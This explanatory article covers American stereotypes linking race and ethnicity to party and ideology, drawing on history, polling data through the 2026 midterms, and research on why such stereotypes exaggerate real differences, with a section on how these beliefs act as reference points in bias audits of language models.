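# Stereotypes linking race, ethnicity and political affiliation, and their use as priors in bias audits of AI systems

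## What the stereotype says and why bias audits depend on it

Many people in the United States expect Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans to be liberal or to support the Democratic Party, and White Americans to be conservative or to support the Republican Party. These expectations are racial-political stereotypes, which are beliefs that the members of a racial or ethnic group hold certain political views or support a certain party. Such beliefs are not false by definition. Black Americans do support the Democrats by a wide margin, though a person can be right about the direction of such a difference and badly wrong about its size.

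The same expectation appears in AI research. Anyone who tests an AI system for racial bias in political matters must first decide what an unbiased result would look like, and that decision usually involves some view of how race and politics are related.

### Groups, parties and ideology

The four group labels are broad. "Hispanic" refers to an ethnicity, so a Hispanic person can be of any race, and "Asian American" covers families from India, Korea and the Philippines. The stereotype also doesn't fit all the groups equally well. Craig, Zou and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed in *Stereotypes about Political Attitudes and Coalitions among U.S. Racial Groups*. In one study they cite, people regarded Black and Hispanic Americans as more liberal than White and Asian Americans. In another, people associated racial minorities as a whole with the Democrats and Whites with the Republicans.

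Part of that disagreement may come from what the researchers measured, since one result concerns liberalism and the other concerns party. Party identification is the party a person says they belong to or lean towards. Ideology is where a person places themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, with "liberal" used in the American sense of left of centre. People in the same party can differ in ideology. In the 1950s Charles Diggs, a Black Democratic congressman from Detroit, wrote to his own party's leaders to denounce its "conservative elements", among them Senator James Eastland of Mississippi. *Exile, Migration, and the Struggle for Representation* (2023), part of an official history of Black members of Congress from the US Government Publishing Office, reports that Eastland, also a Democrat, bragged of having special pockets sewn into his suits for the civil rights bills he wanted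 to block.

As Ahler (2018) points out in *The Group Theory of Parties*, most Democratic politicians now consistently take liberal positions and most Republican politicians conservative ones, but many ordinary supporters do not know which positions go with which party. A survey showing that most members of a group are Democrats therefore does not show that most of them are liberals.

### How the parties came to divide by race

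For about seventy years after the Civil War, Black Americans who could vote mostly voted Republican, the opposite of what people expect today. Jackson (2008), in *Blacks and the Democratic Party*, a FactCheck.org explainer, attributes this to the fact that Abraham Lincoln was the first Republican president and the White segregationists who governed the South were Democrats. The Democratic Party did not let Black people attend its conventions in any official capacity until 1924. *Keeping the Faith*, an essay on the history of Black members of Congress, records that all those who served in the nineteenth century were Republicans.

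Most Black Americans could not vote because they lived in the South, where states had shut them out with literacy tests, poll taxes and the threat of violence. After 1901 Congress had no Black member for 28 years. The next was Oscar De Priest, who won a Chicago seat as a Republican in 1928.

In 1910 nearly 90 percent of Black Americans lived in the South. Over the next two decades about 1.25 million left, mostly for northern cities where they could vote and where both parties had reason to court them. During the Depression, the Democrats could offer these voters relief and public jobs through President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. In 1934 Arthur Mitchell, who had left the Republican Party only two years before, ran against De Priest as a supporter of the New Deal. He won narrowly and became the first Black Democrat in Congress. Social Security excluded farm workers, who were a large part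 of the Black workforce. State and local governments handed out much of the New Deal money and could discriminate when they did so. GPO nonetheless judges the help to have been significant, and credits it, together with local party jobs, with drawing Black voters away from the Republicans.

Most Black voters backed Democrats before most Black Americans identified as Democrats. Roosevelt won 71 percent of the Black vote in 1936, when about as many Black Americans considered themselves Republicans as Democrats, according to figures Jackson reports. A majority did not call themselves Democrats until 1948, when President Harry Truman ordered the desegregation of the armed forces and won 77 percent of the Black vote. Republicans still won a sizeable minority of that vote in the next decade or so, with Dwight Eisenhower getting 39 percent in 1956 and Richard Nixon 32 percent in 1960. In 1964, President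 Lyndon Johnson, who had pushed through the Civil Rights Act outlawing segregation in public places, won 94 percent of the Black vote against Barry Goldwater, the Republican nominee, who had opposed the act.

White Southerners moved away from the Democratic Party. In the middle of the twentieth century they were 25 percentage points more likely than other Whites to identify as Democrats, but they later became less likely to do so. Scholars have debated the cause for decades, with some attributing the shift to civil rights and others to rising incomes. Income per head in the South rose from 60 to 89 percent of the national average between 1940 and 1980, and richer voters might be expected to leave the party that favours redistribution.

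Kuziemko and Washington (2018), in *Why Did the Democrats Lose the South?*, had better data than earlier researchers on why White Southerners left the party. From 1958 onwards, Gallup polls repeatedly asked people whether they would vote for a well-qualified Black presidential nominee of their own party. Kuziemko and Washington classed those who said no as racially conservative. They compared Southern with other Whites, and the racially conservative with the rest, before and after the spring of 1963, when President John F. Kennedy proposed to ban discrimination in businesses that serve the public. Between 1958 and 1980, Democratic identification among White Southerners fell by 17 points relative to other Whites, and a 19-point fall among the racially conservative ones accounts for all of it. Income explained very little. On domestic issues other than race, White Southerners were if anything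 slightly to the left of other Whites, which counts against the view that economic conservatism drove them out.

A single yes-or-no question measures racial attitudes only roughly, and Kuziemko and Washington concede that nobody can cleanly separate those attitudes from people's sense of their economic interest. Still, a competing explanation would have to account for why the departures were so concentrated among people who gave one particular answer to that question.

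The presidents may not have led the change. Schickler argues in *Racial realignment* that top party leaders were among the last to move. According to the British Association for American Studies' *Book Review*, he holds that Black activists and the unions of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labour federation dating from 1935, had joined civil rights to New Deal liberalism by the 1940s. The timing of the shift among voters is compatible with this. The share of Black Americans identifying as Democrats passed one half in 1948, and many White Southerners left the party in the late 1940s and early 1950s, well before Johnson signed any civil rights legislation.

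This history is a plausible source of the stereotype. *Origins and Consequences of Racialized Schemas about US Parties* proposes that people formed racial images of Democrats and Republicans as the racial make-up of the two parties changed. But this history mainly concerns Black and White Americans, and it explains little about why anyone should expect a Korean American or a Cuban American to be a Democrat. It also shows that the expectation depends on the period, because someone who guessed in 1900 that a Black voter was a Republican would usually have been right.

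### Two percentages that are easy to confuse

"Black people are Democrats" and "Democrats are Black people" are claims about different quantities. The first is about the share of Black people who support the Democratic Party, and the second is about the share of the party's supporters who are Black. Knowing one share is not enough to work out the other.

An invented population of 1,000 people makes the difference plain.

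| | Democrats | Not Democrats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Everyone else | 320 | 550 | 870 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

Of the 130 Black people, 100 are Democrats, which is 77 percent. Of the 420 Democrats, 100 are Black, which is 24 percent. The same 100 people appear in both calculations, and only the number underneath changes. Statisticians call each figure a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one thing given another, and write them P(Democrat | Black) and P(Black | Democrat), with the bar standing for "given". Bayes' rule connects them:

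P(Black | Democrat) = P(Democrat | Black) × P(Black) ÷ P(Democrat) = 0.77 × 0.13 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.24

Black people are a minority of Democrats because P(Black), their share of the whole population, is only 13 percent. A group that small cannot make up most of a party with 420 supporters, however loyal its members are. If the population were half Black and the rates of support stayed the same (77 percent among Black people and 37 percent among everyone else), Black people would make up 68 percent of Democrats.

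People do get this wrong. In a 2014 survey that Ahler describes, Republicans guessed on average that 46 percent of Democrats were Black, nearly double the true share. Similarly, PsyPost's *Why Democratic voters intensely dislike the Republican Party* reports a study in which White Democrats, non-White Democrats and White Republicans all pictured the typical Republican supporter as White, highly religious and economically conservative. People can hold this belief about Republicans without assuming that most White people vote Republican.

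The relevant figure for testing an AI system depends on what the system is guessing. If it guesses the party of a Black person from the invented population, the relevant figure is 77 percent. If it guesses whether a Democrat is Black, the figure is 24 percent, so a system that guessed "Black" most of the time would be seriously wrong, even though most Black people in that population are Democrats.

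### Priors, language models and bias audits

A prior is an expectation that someone holds before looking at the individual case. It can be an explicit number. If a sensible observer knew only that a person from the invented population was Black, they would put the chance that the person is a Democrat at 77 percent. Evidence about the individual should then change that estimate, sometimes by a lot. Suppose that 1 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of everyone else, regardless of race, have a sign for a Republican candidate outside their house. Among the 130 Black people, one Democrat and nine others would have a sign, so the chance that a Black person with a sign is a Democrat is 10 percent. A prior does harm when people keep using it after they have better information, or when they apply it to a question it does not answer. A prior can also be an unwritten assumption, such as a test designer's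 unexamined sense of which political answers sound "normal" for a certain kind of person.

Language models are the computer programs that produce text for chatbots and other applications. Developers train a model to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Because that writing contains many remarks about who votes for whom, a model can learn the link between race and party even if nobody meant to teach it.

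A bias audit is a systematic test of whether an AI system treats or describes groups differently. In a simple audit, the auditor writes a set of requests that are identical except for the group they mention, runs each one many times and compares the results. Whether a difference counts as bias depends on the reference point, which is the result the auditor has chosen to treat as unbiased.

Suppose an auditor asks a model to sketch 100 Black people and 100 other people from the invented population and to give each a party, and the model makes 90 of the Black people and 37 of the others Democrats. An auditor who thinks race should make no difference to the answer will report a gap of 53 points. One who thinks the sketches should match the population will find the model 13 points too high for Black people and accurate for everyone else. A third might think a model should never assign a party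 based on race, and would then count all 100 sketches of Black people as failures. More sketches would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what the model should do.

Auditors can use an expectation about how race and politics are linked as the reference point, as the auditor who wants the sketches to match the population does. They can also use it to estimate race when they have no record of people's race, by treating party registration as one of the clues. The expectation can also enter an audit unintentionally through a cue, the word or detail that signals a group to the model. An auditor who chooses a first name, or tells the model to answer as a Black woman, may mean to vary only race but also change the politics that the model associates with the person.

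## What surveys and votes show about race, party and ideology

A base rate is the actual share of a group that has a given trait, such as the share of Hispanic Americans who are Democrats. Judging whether a stereotype exaggerates requires comparing it with the base rate. In the United States, base rates mostly match the direction of the stereotypes, but some groups lean toward a party much more strongly than others. About nine in ten Black voters chose a Democrat for the House of Representatives in November 2026. White Americans lean Republican by a much smaller margin, and most White women voted Democratic in the same election.

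### Party identification

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asks American adults every year which party they identify with or lean towards. These are the 2026 results, in percent, from its tables *NPORS Party ID, Race, Black*, *NPORS Party ID, Race, Hispanic* and *NPORS Party ID, Race, White*.

| | Republican or leans Republican | Democratic or leans Democratic | No lean or no answer |
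|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 39 | 7 |
| Black | 14 | 73 | 13 |
| Hispanic | 29 | 57 | 14 |

"White" and "Black" here mean people who report only that race and are not Hispanic. Someone who reports being both Black and White is therefore in neither row, and a Black Cuban American is in the Hispanic row.

Someone who guessed the party of randomly chosen adults from race alone, always picking the more common party for each group, would be right for 73 percent of Black adults, 57 percent of Hispanic adults and 54 percent of White adults, the last of which is little better than chance.

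These figures include people who only lean towards a party, which makes a large difference. The Arizona television station KGUN 9 reports that in Gallup's telephone interviews with 13,454 adults in 2025, 27 percent called themselves Democrats and 27 percent Republicans. When Gallup added independents who lean towards a party, the totals rose to 47 percent Democratic and 42 percent Republican. Two sources can therefore give very different base rates for the same group just because they treat leaners differently.

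A Pew survey from 2022 and 2023, which offered interviews in English and five Asian languages, is a good guide to Asian Americans' party affiliation. Among registered voters, 62 percent were Democrats or leaned that way, and 34 percent were Republicans or leaned that way. Registered voters are a narrower group than all adults, so these numbers do not belong in the same table as figures for all adults.

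Party identification has shifted in the past few years, most clearly among Black adults. The share who were Democrats or leaned Democratic fell from 81 percent in 2020 to 73 percent in 2026, while the share with no party rose from 5 to 13 percent. The Republican share was 14 percent in both years, though it reached 19 percent in 2025. Among Hispanic adults, the Democratic share rose from 56 percent in 2020 to 63 percent in 2021, then fell to 52 percent by 2025 and rose to 57 percent in 2026. Some of these yearly changes are probably due to chance, because each group makes up only part of the sample.

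### How each group votes

The ballot is secret, so every figure for how a racial group voted is an estimate. One of the most careful for 2024 comes from *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition* (Hartig, Keeter and colleagues, 2025), a Pew study of 8,942 citizens. Shortly after the election, the researchers asked people whether they had voted and for whom. They then checked each person against three commercial lists built from official turnout records. They counted as voters only the 7,100 who said they had voted and had a record of it, which excludes people who falsely claimed to have voted. The lists do not show whom anyone voted for, so vote choice is still self-reported.

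Donald Trump won 55 percent of White voters in this study. Kamala Harris won 83 percent of Black voters to Trump's 15, and 57 percent of Asian voters to Trump's 40. Hispanic voters split almost evenly, with 51 percent for Harris and 48 for Trump.

The margin of error was 1.5 points for all voters but much larger for small groups. In a simple random sample, the margin for a share near one half is roughly 98 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of people. For the 144 Asian men in the study, that would be about 8 points. The real margin was 11, because the researchers gave some respondents more weight than others to make the sample resemble the population, and uneven weights reduce precision. Asian support for the Democratic candidate fell from 70 percent in 2020 to 57 percent in 2024 in these surveys. Combining the errors for the two years gives a margin of about 13 points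 on that change, as large as the change itself. Asian voters probably moved towards Trump, but these data are too imprecise to establish by how much.

Pew interviewed people only in English and Spanish, so the Asian figures leave out anyone who would have needed another language, such as Vietnamese. The researchers also weighted the sample to match party affiliation within each racial group in an earlier Pew survey. This makes the results more accurate if the earlier figures were right, but it means the study is not an entirely independent check on those figures.

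Other polls gave somewhat different estimates of Trump's share of the 2024 Hispanic vote. The exit poll put it at 46 percent, and AP VoteCast, a large survey for the Associated Press, put it at roughly four in ten. The base rate for this group can therefore vary by several points depending only on the source.

### How quickly the figures change

The table shows the Republican share of the presidential vote, in percent. The 2012 figures come from the exit poll run for the major news organisations, and the rest come from Pew's surveys of confirmed voters. The Hispanic figure for 2016 is Pew's, as reported in Mediaite's *Here Are the 5 Biggest Takeaways From Pew Research’s Analysis*. Pew's 2016 sample had too few Asian voters to give a figure.

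| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 59 | 54 | 55 | 55 |
| Black | 6 | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| Hispanic | 27 | 28 | 36 | 48 |
| Asian | 26 | – | 30 | 40 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the White vote hardly moved, while the Republican share among Hispanic voters rose by 20 points. Hartig and colleagues, who had interviewed many of the same people after earlier elections, found that most of the shift after 2020 came from changes in who voted rather than from voters changing their minds. Among Hispanic people who had voted for Trump in 2020, 86 percent voted again in 2024, compared with 77 percent of those who had voted for Joe Biden. Hispanic citizens who voted in 2024 but not in 2020 favoured Trump by 60 percent to 37. Black voters showed a similar pattern, with switches from Biden to Trump largely offset by switches the other way.

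Party identification supports this reading. Between 2020 and 2024, the Democratic lead fell from 24 points to 19 among all Hispanic adults, but from 25 points to 3 among Hispanic voters. Figures for Hispanic voters are a poor guide to Hispanic people in general, because many Hispanic adults are not citizens and many who are citizens do not vote. Of the Hispanic citizens old enough to vote, 41 percent did not vote in any of the three national elections from 2020 to 2024, compared with 20 percent of White citizens.

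Hispanic voters swung back toward Democrats in the 2026 midterms. *What powered Democratic gains with Latinos in 2026?* (Morris, 2026) cites a poll in which Latino voters backed Democrats for the House by 65 percent to 33, compared with 51 to 46 for Harris in 2024. The Democratic lead grew by 27 points. *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (Mesa, 2026) reports a smaller swing of 21 points. Most of the difference arises because Mesa measures from the 2024 House vote, in which Democrats did better among Latinos than Harris did.

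A second poll supports the larger estimate. For the *2026 Midterm Election Voter Poll*, African American Research Collaborative/BSP Research interviewed more than 10,000 voters, recruiting extra Black, Latino, Asian and Native American voters to make the figures for each group more precise. *Voters of Color, ‘Backbone’ of Democratic Midterm Sweep, Now Expect Results* (Ozturk, 2026) reports that the poll found a shift towards the Democrats since 2024 of 14 points among Latino voters, 9 among Asian American and Pacific Islander voters, 8 among Black voters and 4 among White voters. If those are changes in the Democratic share of the vote, the Latino figure matches the rise from 51 to 65 percent that Morris cites.

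Election returns show a similar pattern. According to Morris, the Democratic lead grew by about 22 points from Harris's result in House districts where most residents are Hispanic, and by about 14 in districts less than 10 percent Hispanic. District results cannot prove how any one group voted. But if Latinos cast 60 percent of the votes in a district and swung by 27 points, and everyone else swung by 14, the district would move by about 22 points, so the returns are consistent with the poll. The most extreme case was Starr County, Texas, the most heavily Latino county in the country, which Trump won by 16 points in 2024 and the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico won by 56 in 2026.

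Black voters also moved back toward Democrats. About nine in ten supported the Democratic House candidate, up from roughly eight in ten for Harris, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats won back support from five key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026). About one in ten Black men voted Republican, down from roughly a quarter who had voted for Trump.

These results don't prove that the Democrats have won these voters for good. Midterm electorates are smaller, and this one already leaned Democratic. Mesa notes that 49 percent of the people who voted in 2026 recalled voting for Harris and 44 percent for Trump, even though Trump won the popular vote in 2024. Mesa also reports that 44 percent of voters said they were using their House ballot to oppose Trump, and he will not always be the issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that the Democratic Party was not much more popular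 among voters than the Republican Party.

After 2024, the Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini argued that Latinos had stopped voting by group identity and now voted by ideology, which would make many of them dependable Republicans. Morris treats the 2026 result as strong evidence against that theory, and it is at least evidence against the claim that they are dependable. A prior for Latino voters based on the 2024 result would have put the Democratic share 14 points too low in 2026, and one based on the 2026 result could be just as wrong by 2028.

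### Ideology and party come apart

In Pew's 2019 surveys, 43 percent of Black Democratic voters called themselves moderate, 29 percent liberal and 25 percent conservative. At about that time, more than half of White Democrats called themselves liberal. Someone who assumed that a Black Democratic voter was liberal would have been wrong about seven times in ten.

Many people who call themselves moderate or conservative vote Democratic. Hartig and colleagues found that among Democrats and Democratic leaners of all races, 90 percent of conservatives and moderates voted for Harris, compared with 98 percent of liberals.

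Liberals are also a minority in the country as a whole. In 2025, Gallup found that 35 percent of adults described their views as conservative, 33 percent as moderate and 28 percent as liberal, even though more adults leaned Democratic than Republican. Pew Research Center (2026) sorted the public into nine groups by political and cultural values, and placed most Americans in a "large, politically messy center" where people may clearly prefer one party without sharing its whole outlook. The mismatch between party and ideology therefore exists among Americans generally, but it stands out among Black Americans because so many of them vote for one party.

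### Why Black conservatives vote Democratic

Political scientists have offered several explanations, the best known of which is linked fate. In *Behind the Mule* (1994), Michael Dawson argued that discrimination had made race so important to Black people's prospects that they could reasonably use the group's interests as a shortcut for working out their own. A Black voter with conservative views on taxes or religion might therefore still vote Democratic because they think the party would do more for Black people. Researchers usually measure linked fate by asking respondents whether what happens to Black people in general will affect their own lives.

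If Dawson is right, Black voters should not move towards the Republicans as they become better off. The 2024 results are compatible with this. White voters without a college degree were about 20 points more likely to support Trump than White graduates, and Hartig and colleagues found a smaller gap among Hispanic voters but no meaningful gap among Black voters. But education is only a rough stand-in for wealth, and other theories predict the same result. The survey question is also open to doubt. Claudine Gay, Jennifer Hochschild and Ariel White found in *Americans' Belief in Linked Fate* (2016) that members of other racial groups often say yes to it too, and that people's answers are only loosely related to their political views.

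In *Steadfast Democrats* (2020), Ismail White and Chryl Laird put more weight on social pressure. They argue that supporting the Democrats became an expected part of belonging to the Black community, and that Black people enforce this on one another with approval and disapproval. In one of their experiments, run during the 2012 campaign, students at a historically Black college divided money between Barack Obama's and Mitt Romney's campaigns. Offering some students a little cash for themselves if they gave to Romney drew money away from Obama. The offer had much less effect when students expected others to learn of their choices.

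The experiment is valuable because the researchers varied the social pressure themselves and observed the effect, whereas most evidence for linked fate only compares people who already differ. It is also narrow, because donating someone else's money on a campus is very different from voting alone in a booth. White and Laird's explanation applies to voting only if people still feel bound by the expectation in private, or care about being able to tell friends honestly how they voted.

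White and Laird report that Black respondents were more likely to call themselves Democrats to a Black interviewer in person than when they answered online. Nearly all respondents in Pew's 2024 study answered online, so the social pressure they describe should have had little effect on its figures. It may have affected older face-to-face surveys much more. Part of any apparent decline since then in Democratic identification among Black respondents could therefore come from the change in survey method.

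Trump's better result among Black voters in 2024 is weak evidence that the pressure was easing, because the change came mainly from who turned out and had largely disappeared by 2026. The fall in Black Democratic identification since 2020 is a bigger problem for the theory. But most of those who left the Democrats stopped identifying with any party, which friends and relatives may find easier to accept than becoming a Republican.

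In *The Curious Case of Black Conservatives*, Hakeem Jefferson questions whether there are as many Black conservatives as surveys suggest. He argues that the usual liberal-to-conservative scale works badly for Black respondents because many do not know what the two words mean in politics. Someone might choose "conservative" because they are religious or careful with money, without meaning that they agree with Republican politicians. Among people who do not know the terms, the answer is a weak predictor of which party they support.

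If Jefferson is right, part of the gap between party and ideology is measurement error. It is unlikely to be the whole gap, because people who understand the labels can still hold mixed views. Jefferson's argument is compatible with the explanations from Dawson and from White and Laird, because it concerns what the scale measures, while they are trying to explain votes. Anyone using "25 percent of Black Democrats are conservative" as a base rate should therefore read it as the share who call themselves conservative, not the share who want conservative policies.

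### Differences inside the four groups

National origin makes some of the largest differences in party preference. In a 2020 Pew survey, 58 percent of Cuban American registered voters were Republicans or leaned Republican, while 65 percent of other Hispanic registered voters were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Mexican Americans, by far the largest Hispanic group, mostly lean Democratic. Pew's survey of Asian Americans found that 68 percent of Indian American registered voters were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 42 percent of Vietnamese Americans, 51 percent of whom leaned Republican. A common explanation is that many Cuban and Vietnamese families fled communist governments and preferred the party that seemed tougher on communism, though this does not explain why their children and grandchildren would vote the same way.

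Polls of Latino voters can look different in Florida, where many Cuban Americans live. *Buyer's remorse hits Trump's Latino voters ahead of 2026 midterms* (Contreras, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, Democrats led among Latino registered voters in every sample except Florida's, where Republicans led by 42 percent to 38. That lead had weakened by November, when fewer than half of Florida's Hispanic voters supported the Republican candidate for the Senate.

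The gap between men's and women's votes is wider in some racial and ethnic groups than in others. In 2024, 21 percent of Black men and 10 percent of Black women voted for Trump, according to Hartig and colleagues, while Asian men and women favoured Harris by almost identical margins. White men backed Trump by 20 points and White women by 4. Axios' *Trump came close to winning Latino vote in '24* (2025) reports that Trump won Hispanic men by 50 percent to 48 and Harris won Hispanic women by 52 to 46. That gap is small enough that chance could easily produce it in samples of this size.

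White voters differ so much by religion and education that the label "White" alone conveys little about their politics. Mesa reports that in the 2026 House vote, White evangelical Christians chose Republicans by 82 percent to 16 and White Catholics by 56 to 43. White women with college degrees preferred Democrats by 29 points, while those without degrees preferred Republicans by 16, a 45-point difference in margin.

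Latino voters under 30 moved 50 points towards the Democrats between the 2024 and 2026 House votes, although Mesa warns that this subgroup is small. Among Latinos aged 65 and over, the Democratic lead fell from 16 points to 10.

Being an immigrant may matter too, but the evidence is weak. Trump's share among naturalized Hispanic voters rose from 39 percent in 2020 to 51 percent in 2024, and among naturalized Asian voters from 35 to 46 percent. The 2024 Hispanic figure is based on 143 people and has a margin of error of more than 10 points. Small samples are the usual problem when groups are split further. For example, "Hispanic, so probably a Democrat" is an inadequate prior for a Cuban American woman over 65 in Miami, but few surveys include enough people like her to provide a better one.

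### A comparison with Britain

Ethnic minority voters in Britain have also tended to support the main party of the left. The Ethnic Minority British Election Study, a survey by Anthony Heath and colleagues, found that about two thirds of them voted Labour in the 2010 general election, when Labour won 29 percent of the national vote. Support varied by origin, as it does in the United States. Nearly nine in ten Black African voters chose Labour. Among Indian voters, about six in ten chose Labour and roughly a quarter voted Conservative.

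That loyalty has since become less certain. In the 2024 general election Labour won a large majority but lost four seats with many Muslim voters to independent candidates who had campaigned on the war in Gaza. The only seat the Conservatives gained from another party was Leicester East, which has a large Hindu population of Indian descent. Two former Labour members of Parliament also stood there and split the vote, so the result does not clearly show that Hindu voters had switched parties.

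American expectations about race and party do not fully apply in Britain, even where the words are the same. In Britain, "Asian" normally refers to people with roots in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, and the country has no close equivalent of Vietnamese American Republicans. An American base rate for "Asian voters" therefore describes a different population and party system from Britain's.

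## How a real difference becomes an exaggerated belief

Ahler and Sood (2017) found in *The Parties in our Heads* that Americans guessed on average that 42 percent of Democrats were Black, when the true share was 24 percent. People have the direction right, because Black Americans are far more common among Democrats than among Republicans, but they greatly overestimate the share.

The kernel-of-truth idea is that stereotypes exaggerate real differences. The exaggeration in this case has two main explanations. People may give too much weight to whatever sets a group apart. Or they may overestimate almost any small share, in which case much of the error has little to do with race or party.

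### Overweighting what is distinctive

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, express the first explanation as a formula. It rests on representativeness, which is how much more common a trait is in one group than in a comparison group:

representativeness = P(trait | group) ÷ P(trait | comparison group)

A trait can be representative of a group without being common in it. Only about 17 percent of Florida's residents are 65 or over. But Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in that age bracket, so old people come to mind easily when someone thinks of Floridians.

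A trait's perceived share is its true share multiplied by its representativeness raised to a power θ (theta), with the results rescaled to add up to 100 percent. θ sets how strongly representativeness distorts the belief, and at zero there is no distortion. This is the calculation for Democrats with θ at 0.3, assuming for illustration that 2 percent of Republicans are Black.

| | Black | Not Black |
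|---|---|---|
| True share of Democrats | 24% | 76% |
| Share of Republicans | 2% | 98% |
| Representativeness for Democrats | 12 | 0.78 |
| Representativeness to the power 0.3 | 2.11 | 0.93 |
| True share × the row above | 0.506 | 0.704 |
| Perceived share of Democrats | 42% | 58% |

The same calculation for Republicans gives a perceived Black share of 0.9 percent, compared with an actual 2 percent, so the two parties seem further apart than they are. With θ at 1, the perceived Black share of Democrats would be 83 percent. The value of 0.3 for θ was chosen because it reproduces the survey answer, so the match is not evidence that the formula is right.

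People can overweight a distinctive trait without confusing the share of Democrats who are Black with the share of Black people who are Democrats. Bordalo and colleagues illustrate this with the belief that the Irish are red-haired. People usually overestimate the share of Irish people who have red hair. If they were confusing it with the share of red-haired people who are Irish, they would underestimate it, because Ireland is small and few of the world's red-haired people are Irish.

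The formula also predicts that beliefs about a group will depend on which other group people compare it with. Bordalo and colleagues tested this by showing 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. In the basic version, 13 of the girls wore purple shirts and 12 wore green. Some participants saw boys with the same mix of colours. Others saw the same girls next to boys with blue shirts in place of the green ones, which made green distinctive of the girls and blue of the boys. When the researchers asked which colour was most common in a group, 35 percent of people who saw matching groups wrongly chose the rarer colour. That rose to 46 percent when the rarer colour was distinctive.

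Across six samples with similar designs, totalling 741 people, the effect was about 9 percentage points, and it went in the predicted direction in five of the six. When the researchers used ordered quantities instead of colours, the predicted effect appeared in only three of five samples. The shirts experiment is good evidence that the comparison group can matter, because nothing else changed. It is weaker evidence of how much the comparison group matters for beliefs that people have built up over years of following politics.

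Bordalo and colleagues also compared the actual views of American liberals and conservatives with people's beliefs about those views. People exaggerated the gap between the two groups in 109 of 111 comparisons, some of which covered the same issue in different years, by an average of about 0.6 points on scales of six or seven points. The exaggeration was greater where extreme answers were more distinctive of one side. However, 66 of the comparisons come from a survey that asked where the Democratic and Republican parties stood, which the researchers used as a stand-in for beliefs about ordinary liberals and conservatives. Some respondents may have been thinking of politicians, whose views really are further apart. The data also concern positions on issues, not the racial make-up of the parties. Researchers have since applied the same formula to the output of language models.

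### What people think the parties look like

Ahler and Sood surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov in March 2015. They asked what percentage of Democrats were Black, atheist or agnostic, union members, or gay, lesbian or bisexual. For Republicans, they asked about evangelicals, Southerners, people aged 65 or over and people earning more than $250,000 a year. On average, respondents overestimated each of the eight shares. The largest error was for high earners, with an average guess of 38 percent of Republicans when the actual share was 2 percent.

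Supporters of both parties overestimated the Black share of Democrats. Republicans put it at 46 percent and Democrats at 39 percent. Since Democrats overestimated the share in their own party by 15 points, dislike of the other side cannot be the main cause of the error.

People who said they followed politics closely made larger errors than those who did not, for every group except high earners. This is surprising, because people interested in politics usually know more about it. Ahler and Sood suspect that the news media spread stereotyped images of the parties, which people who follow politics closely see most often. They note that their data show only a correlation.

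A wrong answer on a survey may be a wild guess rather than a false belief. To investigate this, Ahler and Sood ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned participants to four groups of 91 to 98 people. One group answered the original questions and estimated, on average, that 36 percent of Democrats were Black. Ahler and Sood used each of the other three groups to test a different explanation for the error.

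Some people might exaggerate to express a feeling about a party. Ahler and Sood paid participants 25 cents for the whole survey and offered one group an extra five cents for each answer within five percentage points of the truth. That group's average guess was 38.5 percent, with no sign that the money made people more accurate. The bonus was small, but each accurate answer earned a fifth of the base pay.

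People might also overestimate because they are bad at percentages. When a survey asks about Black, White, Latino and other Democrats separately, the answers often add up to more than 100. Ahler and Sood required another group to give answers that summed to 100, and the average estimate of the Black share of Democrats fell from 42 percent to 28 percent, which removed almost two thirds of the excess over the true figure. Ahler and Sood conclude that poor number skills explain little. That is correct for their eight groups taken together, where the average error fell by only about 2 points, but not for the Black share of Democrats. Only 47 people answered the Democratic questions in this version, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the 42 percent figure is probably a poor measure of what Americans believe.

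The same people guessed that 42 percent of Democrats were White, when the true share was 60 percent. Their guesses for Black and White Democrats left about 30 percent for everyone else, compared with a true figure of about 16 percent. When their guesses had to add up to 100 percent, people mostly overestimated the share of Democrats who were neither Black nor White.

The last set of respondents saw each group's true share of the American adult population before guessing its share of the party. On average, they guessed that 43 percent of Democrats are Black, which was higher than in the original version. Some of that increase may come from the on-screen sliders they used to answer, which seemed to raise guesses by about 3 points in a follow-up study. Still, knowing what share of Americans are Black did not make their guesses more accurate.

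### Does correcting the numbers change anything?

Ahler and Sood then tested whether these errors affect how people see the other party. In two experiments with 1,036 and 821 participants, they told some people the true shares of four groups in the opposing party. Others guessed the shares without learning the answers, and a control group guessed only at the end. People who got the true figures learned them well. In the second experiment their average error fell from 28 points to 6.

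In the first experiment, participants placed the typical supporter of the other party on scales for taxes, abortion, gay rights and racial policy. Each scale ended in a position outside mainstream politics, such as taxing all income above a certain amount at 100 percent. Partisans in the control group chose the extreme position 35 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for partisans who had seen the true figures. The corrected group also felt about 6 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, the corrected group was slightly more comfortable, by 2.5 points, with the idea of a supporter of the other party as a relative, colleague or neighbour.

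These effects are small, and the correct figures may not account for all of them. People who only guessed the shares felt almost as warm towards the other party as those who learned the answers. Ahler and Sood suggest that having to write down a number makes people notice how implausible their mental picture is. The experiments also can't isolate the effect of race, because participants learned about four groups at once.

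### People overestimate most small groups

YouGov later asked Americans to estimate the size of 43 groups in the whole adult population. On average, they thought 41 percent of adults were Black, when the true figure was 12 percent. Ahler and Sood's respondents gave almost the same estimate for Democrats, saying that 42 percent were Black. The surveys are from different years, so the comparison is loose, but if people think that four in ten Americans are Black, saying the same about Democrats does not show a belief specific to the party.

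Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, argue that most errors in estimating group sizes come from how people handle uncertainty. Someone who is unsure of a group's share of the population combines what they have observed with a general sense of how large such shares tend to be. As a result, people tend to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. This can be a sensible strategy, because a person's own experience may be unrepresentative.

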